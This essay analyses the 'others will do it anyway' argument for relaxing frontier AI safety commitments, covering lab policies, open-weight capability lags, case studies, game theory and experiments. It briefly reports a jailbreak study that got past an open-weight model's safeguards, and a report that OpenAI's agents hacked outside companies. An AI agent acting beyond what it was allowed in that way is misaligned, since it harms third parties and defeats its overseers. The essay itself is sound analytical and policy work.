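| Clause | What triggers it | Who decides | What the company must disclose | What floor remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2023 | A reckless bad actor likely to cause a global catastrophe soon | Anthropic, in consultation with governments | Its case, as far as possible | None stated |
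| Anthropic, 2024 | A developer that passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic | The overall risk from AI, including its own | None stated |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Evidence of a lead, or of careful competitors, which adds duties | Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer; its board and trust too if marginal risk is a major reason | How it compares with competitors, if it relies on marginal risk | Its plans that do not depend on rivals |
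| OpenAI, 2025 | A confirmed rival system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI's leadership, on advice from its Safety Advisory Group and with oversight by a board committee | The adjustment, and evidence that it stays more protective | Safeguards above the rival's, and no meaningful rise in overall risk |

In every row of the table, the company itself decides whether its departure is justified. Even in its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised only to consult governments, so the policy gave them no power to stop the company if they objected.

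The policies differ more in the minimum safeguards they require. If every rival dropped its safeguards, OpenAI would still have to be more protective than they were, but that would require very little, and only the condition about overall risk would limit how far it could lower its own. Anthropic would still have to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. The comparison is less favourable to Anthropic for extremely capable models. OpenAI's default there is to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards, whereas Anthropic writes that it can't, on its own, guarantee how safe such advanced AI will be.

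Each company can lower its floor by changing its policy. Anthropic needs its board's approval to do this and must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so it could lower the floor and act on the change the same day.

### Starting high or starting low

OpenAI starts with strict safeguards and may lower them if a rival's are weaker. Anthropic now starts with the safeguards it is willing to adopt alone, and adds more if it is clearly ahead or if its rivals prove careful. With perfect information, either approach could lead a company to the same safeguards, strict if its rivals were careful and weaker if they weren't.

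But companies often can't tell how careful their rivals are. Suppose a company makes 100 decisions about powerful models. In 20 of them it knows that its close rivals are careful, in 20 it knows that one of them is careless, and in the other 60 it doesn't know. If it uses strict safeguards by default and lowers them only on proof of carelessness, it applies them 80 times. If it uses weaker safeguards by default and raises them only on proof of care, it applies the strict ones 20 times. The rivals behave the same way in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the 60 decisions where the company doesn't know, and it has some influence over how hard it tries to find out.

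Starting with low safeguards also makes inaction harder to notice. Lowering a safeguard takes a decision, which OpenAI's clause requires the company to announce, whereas a company that fails to raise its safeguards when it should just carries on as before. If two companies both start low, each can wait for the other to prove itself first.

However, a modest promise can be more honest. If a company already expects to abandon a strict promise under pressure, the people relying on it would be better off knowing what the company will really do. A company can also do more than it modestly promised. Anthropic's decision in November to hold back new models is an example, whether or not its policy required it.

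A strict default can be realistic if its exception is temporary. OpenAI's clause has no expiry date. In the earlier example, if the rival went from blocking 20 requests to blocking 60, OpenAI would have to block more than 60, up from 30, but the clause does not explicitly require it to return to 95. A company could instead let each adjustment lapse after a few months unless it confirmed again that the rival still lagged, so the company would need new evidence for as long as it wanted to keep the lower standard.

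## Would others really do it? The evidence

A company that says "if we don't, others will" is predicting whether other companies would do the same thing, how soon, and with what safeguards. It is also predicting whether they would have done it without the company's example.

Together, the answers largely settle the substitution rate, which the futility argument needs to be 1, or very close to it.

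### How far behind the followers are

Researchers have measured how quickly other developers catch up better than any other part of this question. They mostly compare closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the date each major open-weight model's weights became public with the date a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in early November, and it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American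 open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

This method measures how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. It can't show how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level, which was 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. As Raschka notes, labs may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

The lag is longer in cybersecurity, where much of the argument about withholding models has taken place. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a comparison by the research group Epoch AI, which used its own index of hacking ability, built from about fifteen tests. In October the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, made by Z.ai, the Chinese company that signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu.ai. It scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), which puts it six to seven months behind. Some of the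 scores come from only a few tests, so this estimate is rough.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a similar result by running the models itself. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, and the higher one from long attacks on simulated company networks. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

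The measured gap between open models and the frontier depends a good deal on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. One likely explanation is that developers train on the public questions, deliberately or not, which makes their models look closer to the frontier than they are. A lab that wants to argue that rivals are right behind it can therefore cite only the public benchmarks.

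Still, I think it is close to settled that somebody else will match a leading lab's general capabilities. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by more than 14. The timing is much harder to predict, even for a lab with every reason to study its rivals. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it expected another company to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), GPT-5.5 came close within weeks. It completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company in two of ten attempts, against three of ten for Mythos Preview. (AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in six.)

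### What a few months are worth

Suppose a model without safeguards would cause 10 units of harm a month until defenders learn to cope with it in 24 months. If the company releases it today, the total is 240 units. If the company holds back and a rival releases an equally dangerous model six months later, the total is 180. The substitution rate is 180/240, or 0.75, even though the rival was certain to release its model.

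More generally, if the rival arrives after d months and defenders catch up after T months, the substitution rate is

s = 1 − d/T

| Rival's delay | Defenders catch up after 12 months | Defenders catch up after 24 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 6 months | 0.5 | 0.75 |

In this model, with lags like those Raschka and Epoch AI measured, holding back would prevent between an eighth and a half of the harm. If the total harm is large, even an eighth of it is a large amount.

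In the model, defenders catch up on the same date whatever the company does. If they instead start work only when a dangerous AI model appears, the company only postpones the 240 units by six months. So the value of a delay depends on whether somebody uses the time to improve defences, or whether defences are improving anyway.

There is some evidence that defenders can make good use of the time before attackers catch up. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had comparable models. The paper comes from Anthropic and describes the benefits of its own decision, but the number is large enough that the benefit would still be substantial if the count were somewhat overstated.

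Finding a vulnerability doesn't make anyone safer until users install the fix. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a report on fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. GLM-5.3 turned these fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. So publishing a fix can help attackers too, at least for a few days. A head start of several months is probably worth most for software that updates itself quickly, and much less for old industrial equipment that its owners rarely update.

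It may be worth even less for biological threats. Software can be updated overnight, but developing vaccines or stockpiling protective equipment can take years. But T is also long in that case, and a few months without an attack still have some value. A biosecurity specialist could reasonably object that we can't learn much about this case from the cyber figures. I think that's right, and the measured lags don't cover it either.

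### How safe the substitutes are

GPT-5.5 was close to Mythos Preview in ability, but criminals would have found it a poor substitute because OpenAI put strict safeguards on the public version and gave a less restricted version to vetted defenders. If Anthropic had dropped its own safeguards because OpenAI had a similar model, it would have given criminals something OpenAI was refusing them.

GLM-5.3 is a better candidate. Fasano and colleagues got around its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's protected models. Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, refused none of the risky hacking or biology tasks in tests by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

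Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights once they were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

How far behind the nearest rival is thus depends on what the company wants to release. If the model has strong safeguards, the next careful company may be weeks behind. But if it lacks them, the relevant rival is a model that is as capable and as poorly protected, and that has usually been months behind.

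Commentators sometimes skip this step. In June 2026, Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had closed the gap. But GLM-5.2 was then the leading open-weight model for hacking, and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged it "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". Uren was right that defenders should prepare for everyone to have such tools, but it didn't follow that withholding the stronger models was already pointless.

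### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

Lag measurements were taken while the leaders kept releasing models. Cases where a company refused can help show what happens when one does.

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue text in fluent prose. It published a small version but withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter version, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give people time to discuss the risks.

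Others did reproduce GPT-2. In June 2019, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had built his own version and would publish it, but he decided not to after talking to OpenAI and others. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, published a full-size copy that they said cost about $50,000 in computing. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, nine months after announcing it.

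The students' copy appeared six months after OpenAI's announcement, which supports a high substitution rate, but the episode is weaker evidence that holding back is futile than people often claim. OpenAI said in August that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Most of them seem to have kept their copies private, at least for a while, so groups that can build a model don't always publish it. OpenAI's restraint also affected what some of the others did. Leahy, for example, changed his mind about publishing because of the concerns OpenAI had raised.

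The replicators also depended on OpenAI. Its paper described GPT-2's design and the kind of data it had used, and without that paper nobody would have been copying the model in the summer of 2019. Gokaslan and Cohen, who were partly responding to OpenAI's decision to withhold the model, titled their announcement "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too". A company that wants to delay replication may therefore have to withhold its methods as well, which would hinder science and outside scrutiny.

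GPT-2 is weaker evidence about harm. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse. In a Cornell University survey, readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the next largest version, which had been public since August. The last months of withholding probably prevented little harm, because a nearly as credible version was already available. Two students can't copy a frontier model for $50,000 today, so replication now depends on a much smaller group of companies.

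### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

The second refusal was about a customer's use of an existing model. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic would not relax terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

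In February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk. The designation bars the military and its contractors from using Claude for Pentagon work.

Other labs were willing to replace Anthropic. Late on 27 February, within hours of Anthropic's departure, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement to run OpenAI's models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful use" standard for classified work a few days earlier, so at least one willing replacement existed before Anthropic left.

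OpenAI said that it shared Anthropic's objections to mass domestic surveillance and to autonomous weapons without human responsibility, and that its Pentagon contract reflected them. By OpenAI's account, the contract allowed all lawful uses, but barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. Anthropic had wanted limits that applied even where the law set none. OpenAI's limit on weapons depended partly on Pentagon policy, which the government can change. A few days later, after heavy criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Altman conceded that the hurried deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

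Anthropic's refusal may well have led to that extra wording, since it drew public attention to the issue, though OpenAI might have asked for similar terms in a quieter negotiation. If the refusal did improve the terms on which a rival took the work, it had a benefit that we would overlook by only counting the labs willing to replace Anthropic.

Signing a replacement also took much less time than installing one. In late September, seven months after the break, a court ruling allowed the Pentagon to "continue to remove" Claude from its systems (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic's limits had also mattered in practice. According to Stanciuc, the court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

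The harm to Anthropic from refusing came mainly from the customer. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that a California judge held one of the government's two designations to be "unlawful retaliation" in August. The appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September by two votes to one. Anthropic lost the work and had to fight two lawsuits, but it stayed at the frontier, and its Claude Fable 5.2 was the highest-scoring public model on Raschka's index in December. This is a counterexample to the claim that a company would lose all its influence by refusing, although a smaller company might not have survived the same treatment.

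### The same claim about coal

Mining companies and the officials who license them have long argued that if one mine doesn't produce the coal, another will. Courts have had to decide how much proof that claim needs.

In *WildEarth Guardians v. Bureau of Land Management* (2017), the Tenth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, considered four leases for mining about two billion tons of coal in Wyoming. The Bureau, which manages federal land, had concluded that refusing the leases would make no real difference to carbon emissions, because power stations would burn the same amount of coal from elsewhere. Economists call this perfect substitution, meaning a substitution rate of exactly 1.

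The court rejected the assumption because the Bureau had no data to support it and because it contradicted basic supply and demand. If a large supplier withdraws, the price of coal rises. Other mines then produce more, but some power stations switch to gas or other sources. For example, if 100 tons disappear, other mines might replace only 80, for a substitution rate of 0.8. The court told the Bureau to redo its analysis but left the leases in force. It ruled only that the reasoning was inadequate, so a well-supported estimate of 0.95 might have passed.

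In *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning* (2019), a company that wanted to open a coal mine near the town of Gloucester in New South Wales argued that steelmakers would otherwise get their coal from new mines in other countries. Brian Preston, the chief judge of the state's Land and Environment Court, found this speculative because nobody had shown that those mines would open and replace the Gloucester coal. He added that an unacceptable harm does not become acceptable because a hypothetical project elsewhere might cause it too.

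Preston refused the mine for several reasons, including its effects on the landscape and the people of the town, so substitution alone didn't decide the case. His reasoning also contains some tension, because on the separate question of whether steelmakers needed this coal, he accepted that other Australian mines could meet demand. That makes some substitution likely, though it doesn't prove that those mines would produce every missing tonne.

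Other judges have accepted the argument. In 2016, Queensland's Court of Appeal let stand a finding that the proposed Alpha mine would not increase global emissions, because power stations would burn other coal instead. The courts therefore haven't agreed on a substitution rate for coal, and we shouldn't expect them to, because the rate depends on the market.

One can take a standard of proof from the two decisions against substitution. Whoever relies on a substitute has to produce evidence that it exists or will exist, and estimate how much of the harm it would replace. Merely stating that others will step in isn't enough, especially when the harm from the proposed project is certain and the substitute is a guess. Preston's remark about unacceptable harm is instead a moral claim, and would apply even if the evidence for substitution were excellent.

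### How far the standard carries over to AI

It seems right to put the burden of proof on an AI company too, since it wants to depart from its commitment, profits from doing so, and knows more than outsiders about its own model. But perfect substitution was implausible for coal because of economics that work differently for software.

Any number of people can copy an open-weight model, so a single release can replace a withheld model for all of them, whereas each ton of coal withheld takes another ton to replace. Price is also a minor obstacle. In AISI's tests, a long attack run cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. Once a free model is as capable and as poorly protected as the one a company is holding back, the substitution rate for that danger may be very close to 1. It would still fall slightly short because some criminals lack the hardware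 or skill to run a very large model themselves.

Until a comparable model exists, the substitution rate for the most advanced capabilities is close to zero. Other coal mines are usually already open, but a substitute for an AI company's model may be months away, so timing matters about as much for AI as price does for coal.

Unlike opening a mine, releasing an AI model can also help rivals build their own, which weakens the companies' case. Rivals learn what is possible and can train their models on the released model's answers, a technique called distillation. American companies and security agencies have accused Chinese developers of relying on it. If the accusation is right, a leading company's own releases create part of the competition it cites, and the measured lags are shorter than they would be if it held back.

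In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026), the Chinese commentator She Zongming points out that Moonshot improved its model after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. That is a reasonable argument against the view that Chinese developers only copy, but it leaves open whether they would have progressed as far or as fast with nobody ahead of them.

A company that accepted the courts' standard would have to name the substitute, say when and to whom it will be available, and show how well it is protected. In October 2026, a lab wanting to drop the hacking safeguards on a model scoring 160 on Epoch AI's index could have made a respectable case by pointing to GLM-5.3. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 171. No downloadable model scored that high, so a lab that dropped the safeguards on either would have been relying on a substitute that did not yet exist.

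## What the argument does to a race when everyone uses it

Companies that use the replacement argument are predicting one another's behavior, so the substitution rate for AI depends partly on how many of them accept the argument.

### How the reason makes itself true

Suppose five companies have the same safeguard. The first will drop it whatever happens. The second will drop it once one other company has, the third once two have, the fourth once three have and the fifth once four have. All five end up dropping it, and four of them can truthfully say that another company went first. If the second company instead waits for two others, only the first drops the safeguard, even though the last three are as willing to drop it as before.

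If companies act on expectations, a race can start without a careless first mover. Anthropic's former 2024 footnote allowed for this, because a rival could trigger it before crossing any threshold. If two companies had such a clause and each expected the other to go ahead, both could lower their safeguards, which would make both expectations come true. OpenAI's clause can't start a decline in this way, but OpenAI could use it to lower its own safeguards once another company had started one.

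A company's marginal risk doesn't capture harm that companies could prevent only by holding back together. If either of two companies held back alone, the other might still cause the same 100 units of harm. Each company would then have a substitution rate of 1 and a marginal risk of zero. Both figures would be correct, yet none of the harm would occur if both companies held back.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

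Whether two companies can get out of this situation depends on what each would do if it were sure the other would hold back. In each cell of the table, the first number is how good the outcome is for company A, and the second is how good it is for company B.

| | B holds back | B goes ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A goes ahead | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B holds back, A gets 4 by going ahead and only 3 by holding back. If B goes ahead, A gets 1 by going ahead and 0 by holding back. So A goes ahead whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, and each gets 1 when both could have had 3 by holding back.

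Now suppose beating a careful rival is worth 2 instead of 4, perhaps because the winner would be left with an unsafe model.

| | B holds back | B goes ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A goes ahead | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is an assurance game, in which each company prefers to hold back if the other does. Going ahead is still the best reply to a rival that goes ahead, so mutual restraint and an all-out race are both stable. Which one results depends on how likely each company thinks the other is to hold back. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, A expects a payoff of 3p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from going ahead. A should therefore hold back if p is above one half, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it should go ahead whatever the value of p.

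Repetition can have a similar effect. Suppose the companies play the prisoner's dilemma again with every new generation of models, and each holds back until the other defects. Defecting earns 4 once and 1 in every later round, while mutual restraint earns 3 every round. A company then does at least as well by holding back if it values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. That requires little patience, but each company must be able to see what the other did, and there must be a next round. A company that expects the first lab with automated AI research to win permanently may think there won't be one.

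Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a situation in which AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, but a lab that slows down alone risks defeat. Both tables fit this description, since a lab that holds back alone gets 0 in each. The situation is a prisoner's dilemma only if a lab would also go ahead when it knew its rivals had stopped.

The best evidence on that point is how companies respond when a rival holds back, and it is mixed. OpenAI took over Anthropic's Pentagon work within hours, which looks like a prisoner's dilemma. But when Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, OpenAI put strict safeguards on its own comparable model, as a company in an assurance game might, though it may have had other reasons. The labs could be in a different game for each decision.

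How much labs spend to find out what their rivals are doing would also help show which game they are in. This information can change a lab's decision in an assurance game, but not in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where the best move is the same whatever the rivals do. A lab that pays for ways to check its rivals, and lets them check it, is behaving as if it would stop if they did. Support for binding common rules is much weaker evidence, because labs in either game would gain by moving from payoffs of 1 each to 3 each.

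Even in an assurance game, restraint is harder to sustain with more players. Suppose a lab has five rivals and each will hold back with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. If one rival going ahead is enough to spoil the result, a lab that thinks each rival will probably hold back may still decide to go ahead itself.

### A model of the race

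Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let teams choose how much safety to give up, where the tables offer only two options. Their model has n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, and uses these quantities:

- c is a team's capability, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and µ with equal likelihood.
- s is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). It has nothing to do with the substitution rate.
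- e is enmity, from 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins to 1 if a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Each team has skill c and takes precautions s. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, so e measures how much a team minds a rival's success. The parameter µ sets how much skill matters relative to precautions. When µ is large, differences in skill mostly decide the race and cutting corners gains little.

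The solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team could do better by changing only its own choice. One example has two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 2.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ = ε/2. Winning is worth s to the team, so it gains sε/2. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the chance of disaster rises by ε, so it loses ε/2. Since s can't exceed 1, the gain is never larger than the loss, and both teams take full precautions. The general formula is s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With five teams instead of two, s falls to 0.4 and the risk of disaster rises from zero to 60 per cent.

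If each team knows its own capability, a weak team takes fewer precautions because it has little chance of winning otherwise. In equilibrium, a team with capability c chooses a safety level of s = c/(en − e + 1), which here equals c/2. The more capable team still wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk is one third.

If everybody knows everything, the leader's safety depends on its lead. Suppose it is 0.3 ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.5. The follower can overtake it by choosing a level just below 0.2, and will, because a nearly 20 per cent chance of building a working AI is better than losing for certain. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.3, where the follower could overtake it only by giving up safety altogether. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, again up to a maximum of 1. Averaged over all possible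 leads, the risk is 5/12, or about 42 per cent.

| What the two teams know | Risk if e = 1, µ = 2 | Risk if e = 0.5, µ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 56% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 42% |

In this model, knowing more about capabilities can thus make a race more dangerous, and total ignorance is always at least as safe as knowledge. But the second column shows that telling every team everything can be safer than leaving each team with private knowledge.

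The case with full knowledge resembles Anthropic's Appendix A, where the duty to delay lasts only as long as the company's lead. Public rankings of models let a follower see that it is close, and a leader see that it could lose its lead by waiting. Information about rivals' restraint has a different effect, because in an assurance game, proof that a rival has kept its safeguards makes it reasonable to keep one's own. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy about capabilities can make it harder to build trust.

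The paper's percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. Its model assumes a single race with one winner, in which only the winner's precautions matter, whereas AI companies sell their products side by side and a careless company in fifth place can still do harm. The model also assumes that all teams are equally hostile to one another and know either everything or nothing about a given capability. The paper lists partial information, varying enmity and a race that unfolds over time as possible refinements.

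In the model, safety also never helps a team finish first; it only makes the winner's AI more likely to work. In a LessWrong discussion, *AI arms race*, a reader objected that developers need some safety for their systems to work in the real world. If so, they would be more careful than the model predicts, at least about faults that customers notice.

### What people do when somebody else will act

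Unlike people, the teams in the model have no moral scruples. Economists have tested how far people still follow theirs when others might act in their place.

In 2013, Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people money to let a healthy mouse die. According to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*, 46 per cent of the 124 people who decided alone let the mouse die for €10 or less. Another 72 people traded in pairs. A seller with a mouse bargained with a buyer over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. Of these sellers, 72 per cent accepted €10 or less, as did 76 per cent of sellers in a larger market with several competing buyers and sellers.

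This experiment is weak evidence that the replacement argument corrupts people, though it is often cited as proof. Most of the increase came in the pairs, where nobody else could have killed the mouse if the seller refused. Bargaining itself, or sharing the blame with a buyer, may have mattered more. The experiment also compared a single private decision with repeated trading, and the difference disappears when people in both settings decide repeatedly. Breyer and Weimann (2013) argue in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice* that the results should be interpreted in exactly the opposite way.

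Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, isolated the replacement argument much better. Of 252 people, 124 decided alone whether to take €10 and let one mouse die. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, at the same time and without talking. Each could take €10, but if even one member took it, all eight of the group's mice died. The share who took the money was 46.0 per cent among those deciding alone and 58.6 per cent in the groups. (The people deciding alone match those of 2013 in number and result, so the two experiments probably share them.)

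Every mouse in the groups died, mainly because each group had eight members and it took only one of them accepting the money to kill the mice. If group members had refused the money as often as people deciding alone, 54 per cent of the time, all eight would have refused in fewer than one group in a hundred (0.54⁸ ≈ 0.007). In groups of three, everyone would have refused 16 per cent of the time. When one defector is enough, the number of people who can defect matters more than a moderate change in how scrupulous each of them is.

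A second experiment, with 481 people, replaced the mice with a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. Of the people deciding alone, 39.7 per cent took €10 for themselves instead. In groups of eight, 58.3 per cent took the money when members decided simultaneously, and 72.1 per cent took it when they decided in turn, knowing what earlier members had chosen. Once one member had destroyed the group's donation by taking the money, nearly everyone after them took it too.

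The experimenters then ran a surprise second round. People deciding alone hardly changed their behaviour, but among those who had to go first in their group, the share taking the money rose from 43.3 to 76.7 per cent. Most of the first movers who had held back in the first round had seen someone after them destroy the donation anyway. A lab that holds back when its rivals don't might also conclude that restraint achieves nothing.

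These rules favour the replacement argument as much as any rules could, because one person's choice causes all the harm and a second person's adds nothing. Releasing a model that others can freely build on comes close to this, but most decisions by AI companies don't. Even under these rules, Falk and colleagues found that about 18 per cent of the people who were certain their choice made no difference refused to have the mice killed.

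Social norms, meaning shared views of what one ought to do, may explain some of this. In *Social Norms and the Replacement Logic*, Bartling (2015) described a large experiment in which the prospect of replacement had no general effect. People ignored it where a clear norm condemned the act. Where no such norm existed, they were more inclined to act selfishly if somebody else could do so instead, according to *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), a working paper on the same research. The published version (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) says only that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. Norms can also fail, since traders in other experiments have used that excuse while agreeing that one shouldn't.

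If norms do restrain people, safety frameworks may matter beyond the companies that wrote them. As long as everyone regards releasing a dangerous model without safeguards as disgraceful, "others will" is a poor excuse for doing it. The excuse becomes more acceptable each time a respected company cites competition to defend breaking its commitments.

Any single experiment in this field deserves some suspicion, because small design choices can change the result. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) asked many research teams to each design a test of whether competition makes people behave less morally. They then ran 45 randomly chosen designs on 18,123 participants. On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. The true effect varied between designs by about 1.6 times the typical statistical error of a single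 design.

So competition itself seems to do little harm to people's morals on average. The larger effects in the mouse and charity groups came from participants knowing that their own refusal would probably save nothing. But all of these participants were playing for small sums, and none had investors, colleagues or a published promise to consider.

### Would a lone pause achieve anything?

Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a slowdown without a coordinated global mechanism could let the "least cautious" developers catch up, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. On this view, a company that stops alone gets the payoff of 0 in the table, and the other companies keep racing.

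In a one-off prisoner's dilemma that is correct. In an assurance game, stopping alone can change what the other company does, because it tells the other company something. A signal is credible if it would be too costly for somebody who was only pretending. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a company is careful, meaning that it would hold back if others did. That is below the 50 per cent the rival needs, so it goes ahead. Suppose too that a careful company would pause on its own with probability 0.6, and a careless one, hoping for good publicity, with probability 0.1. If the company pauses, the rival should raise its estimate to

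(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.8

and hold back too. A statement in favour of safety would do far less. If every careful company and 90 per cent of careless ones would issue it, the estimate would rise only from 40 to about 43 per cent.

The figures are invented, and a real pause could be much harder to interpret. Rivals may suspect that a company has technical trouble, is short of computing power, or wants to look responsible before selling shares. Axios reports that OpenAI paused its own model training after its agents had hacked into at least two outside companies, which a rival could read as caution or as repair work. Under Irving's plan, a pause ends if nobody follows, so a company gives up less by trying one, but this also makes the pause weaker evidence of the company's motives.

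A company can make its pause more informative by publishing what alarmed it. If it has found that a standard safety technique fails on its newest model, rivals learn that the technique may fail on theirs too. That could help even in a prisoner's dilemma, because a rival that now expects an unsafe model to harm its owner may value winning at 2 instead of 4. Some findings would be dangerous to publish in full, but a company could show them to competitors and government testers.

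Agreeing on a trigger in advance would remove some of the guesswork. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal for developers to stop together when tests reveal dangerous capabilities, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent agreed that labs should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Respondents did not have to act on their answers, so the survey is evidence that experts took the idea seriously well before the current race, but only weak evidence of what any lab would do.

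The case for a company pausing alone is therefore strongest when a rival is almost willing to stop too and can see what the company is giving up. The case is weak when the rival would exploit any lead, or when so many companies are racing that one of them almost certainly would.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), an AI policy specialist who had spoken to many signatories said they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

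Signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces an early count by company, which used LinkedIn for the number of employees:

| Company | Signatures | Share of employees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

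Willison later put the total at 1,324. Mowshowitz notes that SpaceX, which owns xAI, was conspicuously missing. Its absence matters if one company is enough to keep the race going.

The signatories' comments, which akrolsmir (2026) copied in *Pacing the Frontier*, help show which game they think they are in. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", which fits either game. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, came closer to describing an assurance game. He expected coordination to become possible once people in China, the United States and the various labs could all see that the others wanted to slow down too. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, also signed to help establish such common knowledge. For coordination to work, each lab has to prefer joint restraint, know that the others do too, and know that the others know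 this about it.

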